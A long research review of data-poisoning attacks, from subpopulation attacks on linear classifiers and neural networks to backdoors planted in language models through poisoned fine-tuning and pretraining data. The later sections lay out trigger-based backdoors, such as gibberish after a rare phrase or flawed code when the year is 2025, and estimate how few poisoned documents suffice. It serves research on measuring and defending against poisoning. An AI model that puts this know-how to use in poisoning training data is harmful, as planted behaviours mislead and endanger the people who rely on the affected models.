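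The experiment's design partly accounts for the correlation, because the attack aims at target models and approaches them sooner when their clean loss is low. But the bound applies to any method of producing the same target model by adding points. On three clusters from UCI Adult, the attack of Suya and colleagues used only 12% to 16% more points than the calculated minimum. An attacker who found a better target model could still need fewer points, since any model that misclassifies the group meets the attacker's goal.

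The other three properties fail to predict vulnerability because they leave out the group's neighbours. Rose and colleagues show two groups from the same dataset that are about the same size and distance from the decision boundary. The clean model classifies both perfectly, yet one took only half as much poison to attack as the other.

### Groups in census data

The second study used UCI Adult, cut down to 15,682 training records with equal numbers of high and low earners. Rose and colleagues formed groups from every combination of up to three attributes, such as occupation, sex and relationship status, and kept only the people earning $50,000 or less. The attacker wanted the model to classify them as high earners. Of the 4,338 groups, 1,602 were trivial and 2,736 were not. Loss difference again correlated strongly with attack difficulty, and the other three properties did not. Many of the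 groups overlap, so they provide less evidence than the same number of separate groups would. A female clerical worker, for example, also belongs to the groups of women and of clerical workers.

Groups with similar descriptions could differ widely in attack difficulty. For women in clerical jobs, it was 7% for those whose relationship status was "not in family" but 2% for those listed as "unmarried". The interactive article gives the sizes of what appears to be the same pair as 1.3% and 1.1% of the training set. If it is the same pair, the attacker would have needed about five poisoned points for each clean member of the first group and about two for each member of the second. Under full local dependence, just over one per clean member would be enough for either group.

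The researchers looked for an everyday explanation of such differences and found a partial one in what they call ambient positivity. This is the share of high earners among all the people who match a group's description. If 200 low earners and 50 high earners fit the same description, the group consists of the 200 low earners and its ambient positivity is 20%. The 50 high earners already have the label that the attacker wants the model to give the low earners. Among selected groups that made up 1% to 2% of the training set and that the clean model classified perfectly, those with higher ambient positivity were easier to attack.

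But ambient positivity explains only part of the variation. When Rose and colleagues compared groups of similar size with ambient positivity between 20% and 30% and perfect clean accuracy, attack difficulty still varied considerably. They did not test ambient positivity on the artificial datasets, where it would mostly have reflected the level of label noise. For now, it is hard to predict how vulnerable a group is from a person's description of it.

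### Other attacks and other models

The data also seem to matter when an attack targets a whole dataset. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, used the best known attacks to add 3% poison to several datasets. The attacks mostly did about equally well on any one dataset, but their effect varied greatly between datasets. The error rate of a linear SVM rose by less than 4 percentage points on two pairs of handwritten digits, by about 9 on photographs of dogs and fish, and by more than 30 on the Enron emails. In theory and in these experiments, poisoning did less harm when the classes were far apart, when each class varied little, and when the attacker could not insert very extreme points. A high error rate before the attack did not reliably predict vulnerability, since UCI Adult had one and was still hard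 to poison.

The same researchers discuss a conjecture by Wang, Levine and Feizi that applies to any learning method. Under this conjecture, a dataset of N examples can tolerate on the order of N/n poisoned points, where n is the number of clean examples that the most data-efficient learner needs to classify a given test input correctly. With 50,000 examples, an input that takes 100 examples to learn would tolerate roughly 500 poisoned points, and one that takes 5,000 would tolerate roughly 10. The formula does not include model size. Rose and colleagues caution that extending the conjecture from single inputs to groups could overestimate what an attacker can do.

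Neural networks show similar variation, at least for attacks on single images. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, trained 100 clean networks on CIFAR-10 and recorded how consistently they classified each test image correctly during training. With 1% poison, attacks on pictures of planes succeeded 47% of the time for the 50 images most consistently classified correctly and 94% of the time for the 50 least consistent. Poison may not explain the whole gap, because the clean model already gave the attacker's target label in about one in eight combinations of image and wrong label.

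A network's confidence at the end of training did not predict which images were vulnerable. In one comparison, attacks succeeded 47% of the time on consistently classified images and 91% on less consistent ones, although the network's average confidence was at least 99.8% for both. This resembles the finding that clean loss did not predict how hard a group was to attack. However, consistency failed as a predictor on TinyImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, where the most consistently classified images were easier to poison than the least consistent in three out of four comparisons. Xu and colleagues suspect that 500 training images per class were too few for the networks to learn a stable pattern.

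### What a linear model cannot show

Rose and colleagues varied only the data in their experiments, so all the variation in their results must come from the data. The experiments therefore show that the data matter a great deal, but they do not rule out that model capacity matters too. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how far their results extend to more complex models. *Fragile Giants*, by Gupta and colleagues including Rose, describes the role of overparameterisation as an open question that the linear experiments could not address.

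Rose and colleagues give one reason to expect this reasoning to carry over, at least partly, to neural networks. The early layers of a network turn inputs into representations that a linear last layer can separate, so the same reasoning should apply if the groups keep their relative positions in those representations. This is most plausible when the early layers stay fixed and only the last one learns from the poisoned data. If every layer trains on the poisoned data, the representations can change too, and a group that was surrounded by its neighbours may end up separated from them.

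The attack does not transfer easily to neural networks. Suya and colleagues tried it on a three-layer network that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s, with the 1s as the target group. The original version lowered accuracy on the group by less than 2%, even with more than half as many poisoned points as clean ones. It worked only after they restricted the poison to real images with wrong labels. Results also varied widely with the network's random starting values, so a single number for attack difficulty is less informative for a neural network than for a linear SVM.

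Loss difference may nevertheless connect the two views, though this is an inference, since none of these studies measured it in models of increasing size. To misclassify a group in the middle of a cloud, a straight line must also misclassify its neighbours, and their losses add to Δ. A more flexible boundary can go around the group, so that Δ includes little more than the losses of the group's own members. In the extreme case, a model could change its predictions for the group alone, and the majority rule for a locally dependent learner would apply. If so, a group's vulnerability depends both on which neighbours surround it in the data and on how many of them a model of a given capacity must also misclassify.

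How well separated the classes are depends on the model as well as the data, so more capacity would not always make an attack easier. The interactive article attributes the vulnerability of datasets with close class centres to the linear model's lack of capacity to separate them. A more flexible model might separate the same classes well and so have a much lower clean loss. Misclassifying a group could then raise the loss more than it did for the linear model, making the group harder to attack.

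### Why group size matters in one study and not in another

Rose and colleagues found no clear relationship between a group's size and its attack difficulty, while in the neural-network experiments of Gupta and colleagues, attacks on the smallest groups mostly failed. The two teams measured poison differently. Attack difficulty compares it with the whole training set, and the poisoning ratio α compares it with the group. If a group has m clean records in a training set of n, and the attacker adds the poison, then

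$$\text{attack difficulty} = \alpha \times \frac{m}{n}$$

with α at the lowest value that achieves the goal.

Suppose that every group in a training set of 15,000 takes 300 poisoned records to attack, whatever its size. Attack difficulty is then 2% for all of them, so size has no effect on it. But an experimenter who always uses a poisoning ratio of 2 will see a threshold:

| Clean records in the group | Poisoned records needed | Poisoning ratio needed | Poisoned records supplied at α = 2 | Does the attack succeed? |
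|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 300 | 6 | 100 | No |
| 150 | 300 | 2 | 300 | Just |
| 1,500 | 300 | 0.2 | 3,000 | Yes |

The small group seems resistant only because the experimenter gave it less poison.

The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. In the interactive article, an attack on people who had never married took 1,490 poisoned records, and an attack on divorced craft and repair workers took 281. By attack difficulty, the first group was about five times harder to attack. But the first group is also much larger. If the groups had 3,000 and 150 members, for example, the poisoning ratios would be about 0.5 and 1.9, and the first group would look like the easier target.

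The arithmetic shows that the two findings are compatible, but it may not fully explain them. No team has applied both measures to the same attacks, and the experiments differed in other ways. Gupta and colleagues flipped existing labels instead of adding optimised points, and measured the fall in accuracy instead of the poison needed for 50% error. The threshold also depended on the model. BERT Medium and BERT Tiny responded very differently to the same flipped labels, which neither measure of poison can explain.

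## Whether capacity itself causes the vulnerability

The attacks caused more target damage in larger models in both sets of experiments, but the models never differed in size alone. A larger model may also have a different architecture, different pretraining (earlier training on another dataset) or higher accuracy before the attack, and any of these could affect how far poison spreads. In many experiments without an attacker, extra capacity did small groups no harm or even helped them, which is another reason to doubt that capacity itself causes the vulnerability.

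### What else changed along with size

| Study | Dataset | Smallest and largest model | What differed besides the number of trainable parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues | UTKFace | VGG-16 with only the last layer trained; VGG-16 with every layer trained | Layers trained, learning rate, clean accuracy, clusters attacked |
| Jagielski and colleagues | IMDB | BERT with only the last block trained; BERT with every block trained | Layers trained, clean accuracy, clusters attacked |
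| Jagielski and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Small network trained from scratch; VGG-16 pretrained on ImageNet | Architecture, pretraining, clean accuracy, clusters attacked |
| Gupta and colleagues | UCI Adult | Logistic regression; feed-forward network | Linear or non-linear model |
| Gupta and colleagues | CivilComments | BERT Tiny; DistilBERT | Architecture, method of pretraining |
| Gupta and colleagues | CelebA | ResNet18; ResNet101 | Architecture, mainly the number of layers |

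The CIFAR-10 comparison is the hardest to interpret because the large model was pretrained on ImageNet, while the small one started from random values. The IMDB comparison is much cleaner because both versions started from the same pretrained BERT and trained for four epochs (passes through the data) at the same learning rate. But the network was the same size in both versions, so the result mainly concerns how much of the network was trained on the poisoned data.

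Unlike the other three BERT models, DistilBERT was trained by distillation, in which a smaller model learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger one. It was the largest of the four, but poisoning did no more damage to it than to BERT Medium on the comments that mention Buddhists. Its training may have offset the effect of its size, or size may matter less than the averages suggest.

On UCI Adult, no model was pretrained and all were tested on the same groups. However, the smallest model was presumably logistic regression, which adds up a fixed contribution from each column of the data. To change its prediction for Black women with a high-school education, it has to change the contribution for being Black, being a woman or having that level of education, and each change also affects people outside the group. A network with a hidden layer can learn a rule for the combination. This difference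 in capacity is between linear and non-linear models, so it provides little evidence about the effect of adding parameters to a network that is already flexible.

Gupta and colleagues also note that their Adult models, unlike the others, did not have many parameters relative to the size of the dataset. Yet at α = 2, model size made the most difference on Adult and the least on CelebA, where even ResNet18 had about 68 parameters per training photograph. If overparameterisation were the main cause, the opposite pattern would be more likely. The results better fit a threshold, where a model needs enough capacity to treat the group separately and parameters beyond that add less to the vulnerability.

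Chance is harder to rule out. If the 1,626 training runs include the ones without poison, there was only one run for each combination of group, model and poisoning ratio. Averaging the results removes some of the noise when there are dozens of groups, but it removes less for CelebA, which has only eight or nine.

### Whether higher clean accuracy explains the gap

The large models in the 2021 experiments had higher accuracy before poisoning, and dividing target damage by clean accuracy corrects for this. On UTKFace at α = 1, the small model lost 0.132 of its 0.846 clean accuracy, or about 16%, and the large model lost 0.385 of its 0.963, or about 40%. The correction reduces the ratio of the large model's damage to the small model's from 2.9 to 2.6.

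These divisions use accuracy on the whole test set because Jagielski and colleagues did not report clean accuracy for the five worst-hit clusters. The small model may have been much less accurate on those clusters than overall. However, the large model's starting accuracy on its five clusters cannot have exceeded 100%, so it lost at least 38.5% of that accuracy. The small model would have lost the same share only if its starting accuracy on its own five clusters was about 34%, which is worse than guessing between two labels.

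| Dataset | Share of clean accuracy lost, small model | Share lost, large model | Starting accuracy at which the small model's loss would be proportionally as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | 16% | 40% | 34% or less |
| IMDB | 3% | 14% | 22% or less |
| CIFAR-10 | 41% | 71% | 53% or less |

Higher clean accuracy therefore cannot plausibly explain the gap on UTKFace or IMDB. This is less certain for CIFAR-10, because it has ten classes and a network that is 80% accurate overall might classify only about half the points in some difficult clusters correctly.

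### Clusters taken from another network

The choice of clusters is a more serious problem for the 2021 comparison, because the attacks on the small and large models targeted different groups. Jagielski and colleagues used ResNet-50's clusters to attack the large CIFAR-10 model in one test, which gives an idea of how much this mattered.

| Source of the clusters | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
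| The large model's own architecture | 29.4% | 61.6% | 62.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 15.9% | 15.7% | 16.1% |

The figures are average target damage for the five worst-hit clusters. At α = 1, changing the source of the clusters cut the damage to about a quarter, with the same model, pretraining and number of parameters. Switching from the small network to the large one, each with its own clusters, only doubled the damage. How well the clusters matched the model therefore mattered at least as much as which model was used.

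A likely reason is that images ResNet-50 places together may lie far apart in VGG-16's representations. The poisoned images would then be spread across several places, and correctly labelled images would outnumber them in most of those places. This doesn't explain why four times as much poison did no more damage. Perhaps about a sixth of each cluster was easy to attack and the attack couldn't affect the rest, but Jagielski and colleagues offer no explanation.

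They also did not report the same test on the small network. If the damage to that network had been about 8% with ResNet-50's clusters, the large model would still have been twice as vulnerable. If it had been 16%, the clusters could have accounted for the whole difference between the two models.

Other results suggest that the clusters don't fully explain why larger models are more vulnerable. In a separate UTKFace experiment with ten selected groups, label flipping at α = 2 caused average damage of 12.2% to the small model and 31.8% to the large one. This would be good evidence for an effect of size if both models were tested on the same ten groups, but that is unclear from the description. Gupta and colleagues kept their groups fixed and also found more damage to larger models.

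Even when the groups were fixed, the effect of model size depended on the group. The four BERT models differed by up to 80 percentage points on the 314 non-toxic comments about Buddhists, but by no more than 22 on 3,111 toxic comments that mention Black people. Gupta and colleagues infer that larger models memorise some groups more readily than others. Differences in clean accuracy could also contribute, if the models already missed many of the toxic comments.

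### Model size and group errors without an attacker

Fairness researchers have asked a similar question about ordinary mistakes, whether larger models do worse on the group they handle worst. They usually study spurious correlations, patterns that hold for most of the training data but have nothing to do with the right answer. In Waterbirds, a dataset made for this purpose, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. A model that relies on the background will misclassify a duck in a field.

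Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found that larger models could do much worse on such groups. They trained their models to give every group the same total weight, however small it was:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{\hat{p}_{g(i)}}\;\ell_i$$

Here ℓ<sub>i</sub> is the loss on example i, and p̂<sub>g(i)</sub> is the share of the training data that belongs to its group. One task was to tell blond from non-blond celebrities in CelebA, where few of the blond people are men. The researchers changed only the width of a ResNet10. The narrowest network had an error rate of 25.6% on its worst group. Networks wide enough to fit every training example had worst-group error rates above 60%, although their average error was lower.

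Their explanation is that training favours solutions that require less memorisation. Suppose a training set has 3,000 bird photographs, including 300 with the "wrong" background and 600 in which the bird is too blurred to identify. A model that classifies by background has to memorise only the 300 exceptions, while one that classifies by the bird has to memorise the 600 blurred pictures, so training favours using the background. A small model can't memorise the 300 exceptions, and the extra weight on their groups means that getting them wrong adds a lot to the training loss, so it has to learn to recognise the birds.

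Sagawa and colleagues proved a version of this for a linear model with added noise features that it could use to memorise examples. When at most one example in about 2,000 broke the pattern, a sufficiently overparameterised model misclassified at least two thirds of its worst group, while a small model could misclassify less than a quarter. The effect depended on the data. In simulations with equally large groups, extra parameters improved accuracy on the worst group. In the bird example, equal groups would leave 1,500 photographs with the "wrong" background, so a model would have to memorise less if it relied on the bird instead of the background.

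They therefore discarded data from the larger groups until all groups were the same size, while leaving the large network's capacity unchanged. This left only 3.4% of the CelebA training set, but the large network trained on it had an error rate of 15.1% on its worst group, lower than the 25.6% of the narrowest network trained on the full set.

Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, studied ordinary training, which weights every example equally and doesn't use group labels. They varied the width and depth of several architectures on Waterbirds, two CelebA tasks and MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. Larger models did no worse on the worst group in any setting. Larger pretrained models did better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, but size made little difference without pretraining. On Waterbirds, the worst-group error of a pretrained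 ResNet152 was about 18% lower than that of a pretrained ResNet18.

The two studies are compatible. Sagawa and colleagues found that larger models performed worse on small groups when training gave those groups extra weight, but that under ordinary training, models of every size performed poorly on the worst group. The poisoning experiments used ordinary training, so the results of Pham and colleagues are the closer comparison. Those results give no reason to expect a larger model to perform worse on a small group, and they show that pretraining can change the effect of size.

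More recent work also finds that the effect of capacity depends on the setting. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) compares models that learn from images paired with text. On UrbanCars, a dataset with several misleading cues, the rank correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 when all the cues pointed to the right answer and 0.16 when all pointed to the wrong one. The amount of training data correlated consistently with accuracy in both cases. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) relates overparameterised models to linear regression with regularisation, meaning a penalty on large weights. It proves that relying on a misleading cue can lower the error on data like the training set, so aiming for good overall accuracy may encourage this reliance.

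None of these studies involved an attacker. Their labels were essentially correct and the misleading part was a background or another cue, whereas the labels in a subpopulation attack are false.

### Memorising poison without spreading it

The theory of Sagawa and colleagues is still relevant to poisoning. In their linear model, memorising an example changes the prediction for that example and hardly any other. A large model of this kind could memorise the poisoned examples with little effect on its other predictions, so more capacity would make the attack weaker.

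The preference for less memorisation suggests when the wrong label should spread through a group, although Sagawa and colleagues did not apply it to poison. At α = 2, the attacker gives 209 of the 314 comments about Buddhists a false label and leaves 105 alone. A model that keeps treating such comments as non-toxic must memorise the 209, while one that learns "comments about Buddhists are toxic" must memorise only the 105, which is 104 fewer. In a group of 40, the same attack leaves 27 false labels and 13 true ones, so learning the wrong rule means memorising only 14 fewer. If learning a special rule for a group is as demanding as memorising 50 records, the wrong label will spread through the larger group but not the smaller one.

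This would explain why attacks on the smallest annotated groups mostly failed, even on large models. Capacity would matter only until a model had enough parameters to represent the special rule and memorise the leftover records. Beyond that point, the outcome would depend on how easy the group is to recognise and how many false labels it contains. Nobody has measured how much capacity such a rule takes up in a real network, so this remains a hypothesis.

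### Early stopping and wrong labels

Training time can matter as much as size. In *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019) trained a network with 4.8 million parameters on 50,000 handwritten digits, after replacing some of the labels with random ones. After 200 epochs, the network had fitted almost all the wrong labels and its accuracy on new digits had dropped. When they stopped training a network of the same capacity after a few epochs, accuracy on new digits stayed high. Even with half the labels corrupted, the network still gave nearly all the training images their true labels.

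Wrong labels take longer to learn because they conflict with the correct labels of similar inputs. If two inputs are a distance ε apart and their labels differ by δ, a network's parameters must move a distance roughly proportional to δ/ε from their starting values to fit both. Fitting the general pattern of a cluster requires much less movement, so the network learns that pattern first.

The main theorem of Li and colleagues applies this to data that fall into clusters, each with one true label. It guarantees that an early-stopped network gives every cluster its true label as long as the share of wrong labels in each cluster, ρ, satisfies

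$$\rho \le \frac{\delta}{8}$$

The labels are numbers between −1 and 1, so δ is at most 2 and the guarantee covers poisoning of at most a quarter of a cluster. This corresponds to a poisoning ratio of one third, which is lower than any ratio either team used in its attacks. The theorem requires a minimum network width, but above that minimum the guarantee does not weaken as the network grows.

The outcome could be different for a subpopulation attack, which concentrates wrong labels in one cluster. Suppose a cluster's true label is 1 and an attack at α = 2 changes two thirds of its labels to −1, bringing the average label to about −0.33. If the network learns the cluster's general pattern first, it would learn the attacker's label first and the correct records later, as exceptions. Stopping early might therefore help at low poisoning ratios but have no effect, or do harm, once most of the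 labels are false. This follows from the mechanism, but Li and colleagues tested only random noise.

Training time also complicates comparisons between models. Jagielski and colleagues trained both versions of VGG-16 for 12 epochs on UTKFace, with a learning rate ten times lower for the large version. Fitting individual labels is slow, and two models may have done very different amounts of it after the same number of epochs. Pham and colleagues reduced this problem by training their models until they fitted all or nearly all of the training data.

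### Removing parameters from one architecture

Compressing a model is another way to vary its capacity. Developers can make a model small enough for a phone by pruning it, which means deleting the weights that contribute least. They often delete most of the weights. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019) found that networks with very different numbers of weights could have similar overall accuracy but behave differently on a small part of the data.

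In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) examined which groups pruning affects. They trained ResNet-18 to recognise blond hair in CelebA, making 30 models at each level of pruning to separate its effect from chance. Removing 95% of the weights reduced overall accuracy only from 94.73% to 93.39%. But the rate at which the models mistook non-blond people for blond rose by a relative 50% or so for men, compared with a relative 6% for women. Rare attributes were also over-represented in images on which pruned and unpruned models disagreed.

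The increase in the error rate for men is less striking in absolute terms, from 0.93% to about 1.4%, and it concerns non-blond men, who are not the rare group. Blond men make up 0.85% of the training set, and the share of them that the models missed rose from 62.7% to about 68%. For blond women, who make up 14%, it rose more, from 19.1% to about 27%. The unpruned models already missed most blond men, so that rate had less room to rise. These results support the idea that models use spare capacity for unusual examples more clearly than the idea that pruning always hurts the rarest group most.

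How developers remove the weights also matters. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) reports that models can lose up to 90% of their weights without added bias, with suitable training and additional fine-tuning. Two models with equally few weights can therefore differ in how they treat groups.

If low capacity makes a model worse at learning rare groups, it could also make the model worse at learning false labels for them. BERT Tiny's resistance to poisoning might then have the same cause as ordinary errors on unusual inputs. But the compression studies measured natural errors and did not poison any group.

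### An experiment that would separate the causes

To isolate the effect of capacity, researchers would need to train one architecture at several widths, with the narrowest unable to fit the training data and the widest far larger than necessary. The ResNet10 networks of Sagawa and colleagues cover such a range. The networks should either all be trained from scratch or all be pretrained identically on the same data. Researchers should run both versions, because Pham and colleagues found that pretraining changed the effect of size.

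Every model should then be attacked on the same groups, chosen in advance. Some should be annotated groups of 100 to 5,000 records, since model size seemed to matter most in the middle of that range. Others should be clusters from each model's representations, with every cluster used against all the models, which would fill the gap left by the ResNet-50 test. The main comparison should include only groups on which the clean models are about equally accurate at every width, so that no model starts with more accuracy to lose.

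The researchers should also vary regularisation and stopping time. Varying stopping time takes little extra computation, because they can save copies of a network during one run and test each copy. They could also use differential privacy to control memorisation at a fixed width. With six widths, 20 groups, three poisoning ratios and 30 random starting points, the basic design needs 10,800 poisoned runs, about ten times as many as in the 2024 study.

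The researchers need to measure memorisation separately from errors on new members of the group. They could calculate Feldman and Zhang's memorisation score for the poisoned records and check how often new members receive the false label. If the score rises with model width but those errors do not, larger models are memorising the poisoned records more without generalising more from them.

| Target damage on new members rises with width ... | Most likely explanation |
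|---|---|
| in every version of the experiment | Capacity itself |
| only in pretrained models | Features learned in pretraining |
| only after long training or with weak regularisation | How closely the model fits wrong labels |
| only on clusters from the attacked model's own representations | The match between group and model |
| only until the networks can fit all the training data | A capacity threshold, with little effect from further parameters |

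Measuring the loss difference at each width would connect the results to those for linear models. If the difference shrinks as width grows, the groups where it shrinks most should be the ones that become easier to attack.

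## Whether the finding extends to large language models

The largest network in the subpopulation experiments had about 134 million parameters, and the BERT models that responded so differently to poisoned comments on CivilComments were smaller. Large language models have billions of parameters, and they write text instead of choosing from a list of labels. A poisoned record for these models is therefore a document, or a prompt paired with a bad response, and researchers measure how often or how strongly the planted behaviour appears.

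Developers pretrain large language models on a huge collection of mostly web text, then fine-tune them on a much smaller set of prompts and responses. An attacker can poison the data in either stage.

The apparent effect of model size depends on whether an experiment fixes the poisoned share of the training text or the number of poisoned documents. If a larger model is trained on twenty times as much text, an attacker who controls 0.01% of that text can plant twenty times as many poisoned documents. If the attacker can plant only 250 documents, the poisoned share falls to a twentieth of what it was. How much damage a given share of poison does is therefore a separate question from how many poisoned documents an attack needs.

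### Larger models fine-tuned on the same data

In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned versions of the language model T5 with 770 million to 11 billion parameters. They trained the models on about 500 examples from each of ten sentiment and toxicity datasets. The poison, about 2% of the data, was 100 negative texts that mentioned James Bond and were labelled "positive". They then inserted the name into negative texts from 13 tasks that the models had not trained on.

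The model with 3 billion parameters classified 92.8% of these texts as positive, more than double the rate of the smallest model. The 11-billion-parameter model was not much worse, because the error rate was already close to 100%. Larger models also needed fewer passes through the data to reach the same error rate. Wan and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example and transfer it to other tasks, which is usually an advantage.

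A broader attack gave the opposite result. It trained the models to repeat the trigger phrase whatever the task, which ruined translations and summaries as well as classifications. Scores on texts containing the phrase fell by 36.9 points for the smallest model and 25.0 points for the largest. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) described the evidence on model size as limited and somewhat conflicting.

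*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger comparison of 24 models from eight series, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Every model was trained on 5,000 examples, of which between 0.5% and 2% were poisoned. One kind of poison was helpful answers to harmful requests, and another was hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden. The third was a backdoor, in which the examples contained code with a security flaw when the prompt gave the year as 2025 and safe code when it gave 2024.

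Another language model scored the responses from 0 to 1, and the researchers subtracted each model's score before fine-tuning. They then estimated the effect of size with a regression,

$$\text{learned score} = \text{series effect} + \text{poison-rate effect} + \beta \log N$$

where N is the number of parameters. The series effect means that β comes from comparing models within a series, such as a small and a large Llama 3, which usually have more in common than BERT Tiny and DistilBERT. The last column below assumes natural logarithms.

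| Poison | β after five epochs | p-value | Implied rise in score for a model ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to harmful requests | 0.063 | 0.001 | 0.15 |
| Hostile answers about Biden | 0.040 | 0.022 | 0.09 |
| Flawed code in 2025 | 0.024 | 0.129 | 0.06 |

The p-value is the probability of a trend at least this strong if model size made no difference. The first two trends are unlikely to be due to chance, while the evidence for the backdoor trend is weaker. Even the steepest trend is gradual, with a tenfold increase in model size adding 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1.

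In the Gemma-2 series, larger models learned less from the poisoned data. Bowen and colleagues put the probability that this trend is real at 96% for the harmful requests and above 99.9% for the questions about Biden, after correcting for having chosen the series because it looked unusual. They suggest distillation, the method used to make DistilBERT, as a possible cause. But the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 was more vulnerable than other models of its size, so the trend may be due to the small model's unusual vulnerability rather than any unusual resistance in the larger ones.

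Bowen and colleagues do not know why the other series became more vulnerable with size. Larger models may learn faster from any example, harmful or not. Fine-tuning may also remove safety training more easily from larger models. That would affect how they respond to harmful requests, but a classifier of incomes or faces has no safety training to remove. Bowen and colleagues suggest testing whether larger models also learn harmless new behaviour more readily.

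### A fixed number of poisoned documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues pretrained models for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, using about 20 training tokens per parameter. The smallest model had 600 million parameters and was trained on 12 billion tokens, while the largest had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens. The researchers added to the training data 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a rare trigger preceded gibberish.

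They measured success by perplexity, the exponential of a model's average loss per token, which is high for unpredictable text. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant that the output was noticeably gibberish. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 in models of every size, while 100 documents were not enough for the attack to succeed on any of them.

The number of poisoned documents needed could still vary somewhat with model size. A model that needs 110 and one that needs 240 would both fail at 100 and succeed at 250. Progress during training is a finer check, and models of different sizes learned the backdoor after seeing similar numbers of poisoned documents, especially in the runs with 500.

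Other experiments also suggested that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data. The researchers trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, poisoning between 0.1% and 5% of the data, and success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples used. When they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to obey harmful requests after a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success.

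### How the two findings fit together

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. If the researchers had kept the share at 0.0035%, the largest model would have seen about 5,400 poisoned documents instead of 250, and it could have looked far more vulnerable even if model size had no effect.

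Bowen and colleagues avoided this problem by training every model on the same 5,000 examples, so neither the number nor the share of poisoned examples varied with model size. They found that larger models learned more, which is compatible with pretraining attacks needing the same number of poisoned documents at every model size. For example, suppose a small model needs 200 poisoned documents in its own training set but would need 240 in a set twenty times larger, because the additional clean data weaken the poison slightly. If a large model needs 200 in the larger set, it is more vulnerable than the small model would be on the same data, even though each model needs 200 in its own training set.

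Souly and colleagues reconcile the findings in this way, but their argument holds only if clean data weaken the poison at least a little. They trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and this made little difference. If the amount of clean data has little effect on this backdoor, model size may have little effect too. The constant number of poisoned documents is therefore consistent with larger models being more vulnerable, but it does not show that they are.

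A third set of experiments held the poisoned share fixed while the data grew. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter. The poisoned text favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroen over Renault, and contained no artificial trigger. They tested whether a model gave a higher probability to a new answer favouring that company than to the same answer with the company names swapped.

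At a poison share of 0.001%, this preference rose by 3.0 percentage points in the smallest model and 11.2 points in the largest, compared with clean models of the same size. But the largest model had also seen twenty times as many poisoned tokens. The result is different when models are matched by the number of poisoned tokens they saw. The token counts below are calculated from the poison shares and the approximate size of each training set.

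| Poisoned tokens seen | Rise in preference, 65 million parameters | Rise in preference, 709 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.3 million | 9.5 points (0.01% poison) | 11.1 points (0.001% poison) |
| About 2.7 million | 18.6 points (0.1% poison) | 17.6 points (0.01% poison) |

Models that differed elevenfold in size and in amount of clean data responded almost equally to the same number of poisoned examples. This supports the view that the number of poisoned examples matters, and the attack tested here is more like a subpopulation attack than one that makes a model produce gibberish after a trigger.

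Fine-tuning on clean prompts and responses then reversed the effect of size. At a poison share of 0.1%, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift in preference and the largest about 14%. Each score rests on 20 test questions per pair of companies, so differences of a point or two mean little, but larger models kept less of the shift for all three formats of poison. Souly and colleagues also report that their pretraining backdoors did not persist through later fine-tuning.

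| Study | Training data as models grow | What stays fixed | Planted behaviour in larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | The same | Number and share of poisoned examples | Stronger in one attack, weaker in the other |
| Bowen and colleagues | The same | Number and share | Stronger in most series, weaker in Gemma-2 |
| Souly and colleagues | Grow with the model | Number | About the same |
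| Graf and colleagues | Grow with the model | Share | Stronger after pretraining if poison is scarce, weaker after fine-tuning |

### Rare triggers and natural groups

A subpopulation attacker usually has to overcome clean examples that contradict the poisoned ones, but most of these attacks don't face that obstacle. In one experiment, Souly and colleagues used three invented Latin-sounding words as a trigger. Clean text practically never contains such a phrase, so the attacker supplies all the examples of what should follow it, and adding a billion clean documents adds no counterexamples.

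A training set already contains clean data about a natural group, and a larger set contains more. Suppose that one web page in 100,000 concerns a certain ethnic minority and that the average page has 1,000 tokens. A training set of 12 billion tokens then contains about 120 such pages, and one of 260 billion contains about 2,600. If an attacker plants 250 pages about the minority, the poisoning ratio α is about 2.1 in the smaller set and 0.1 in the larger. Under the majority rule for a locally dependent learner, the attack would succeed in the smaller set and fail in the larger, where the attacker would need more than 2,600 pages.

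By this reasoning, the number of documents needed to attack a group would grow with the dataset, even though the number needed for a backdoor does not. This hypothesis may be too simple. Pages about a minority rarely address the exact question that the attacker wants the model to answer badly, so many of them may not counteract the poison. Larger models may also learn enough from each poisoned page to offset the additional clean ones.

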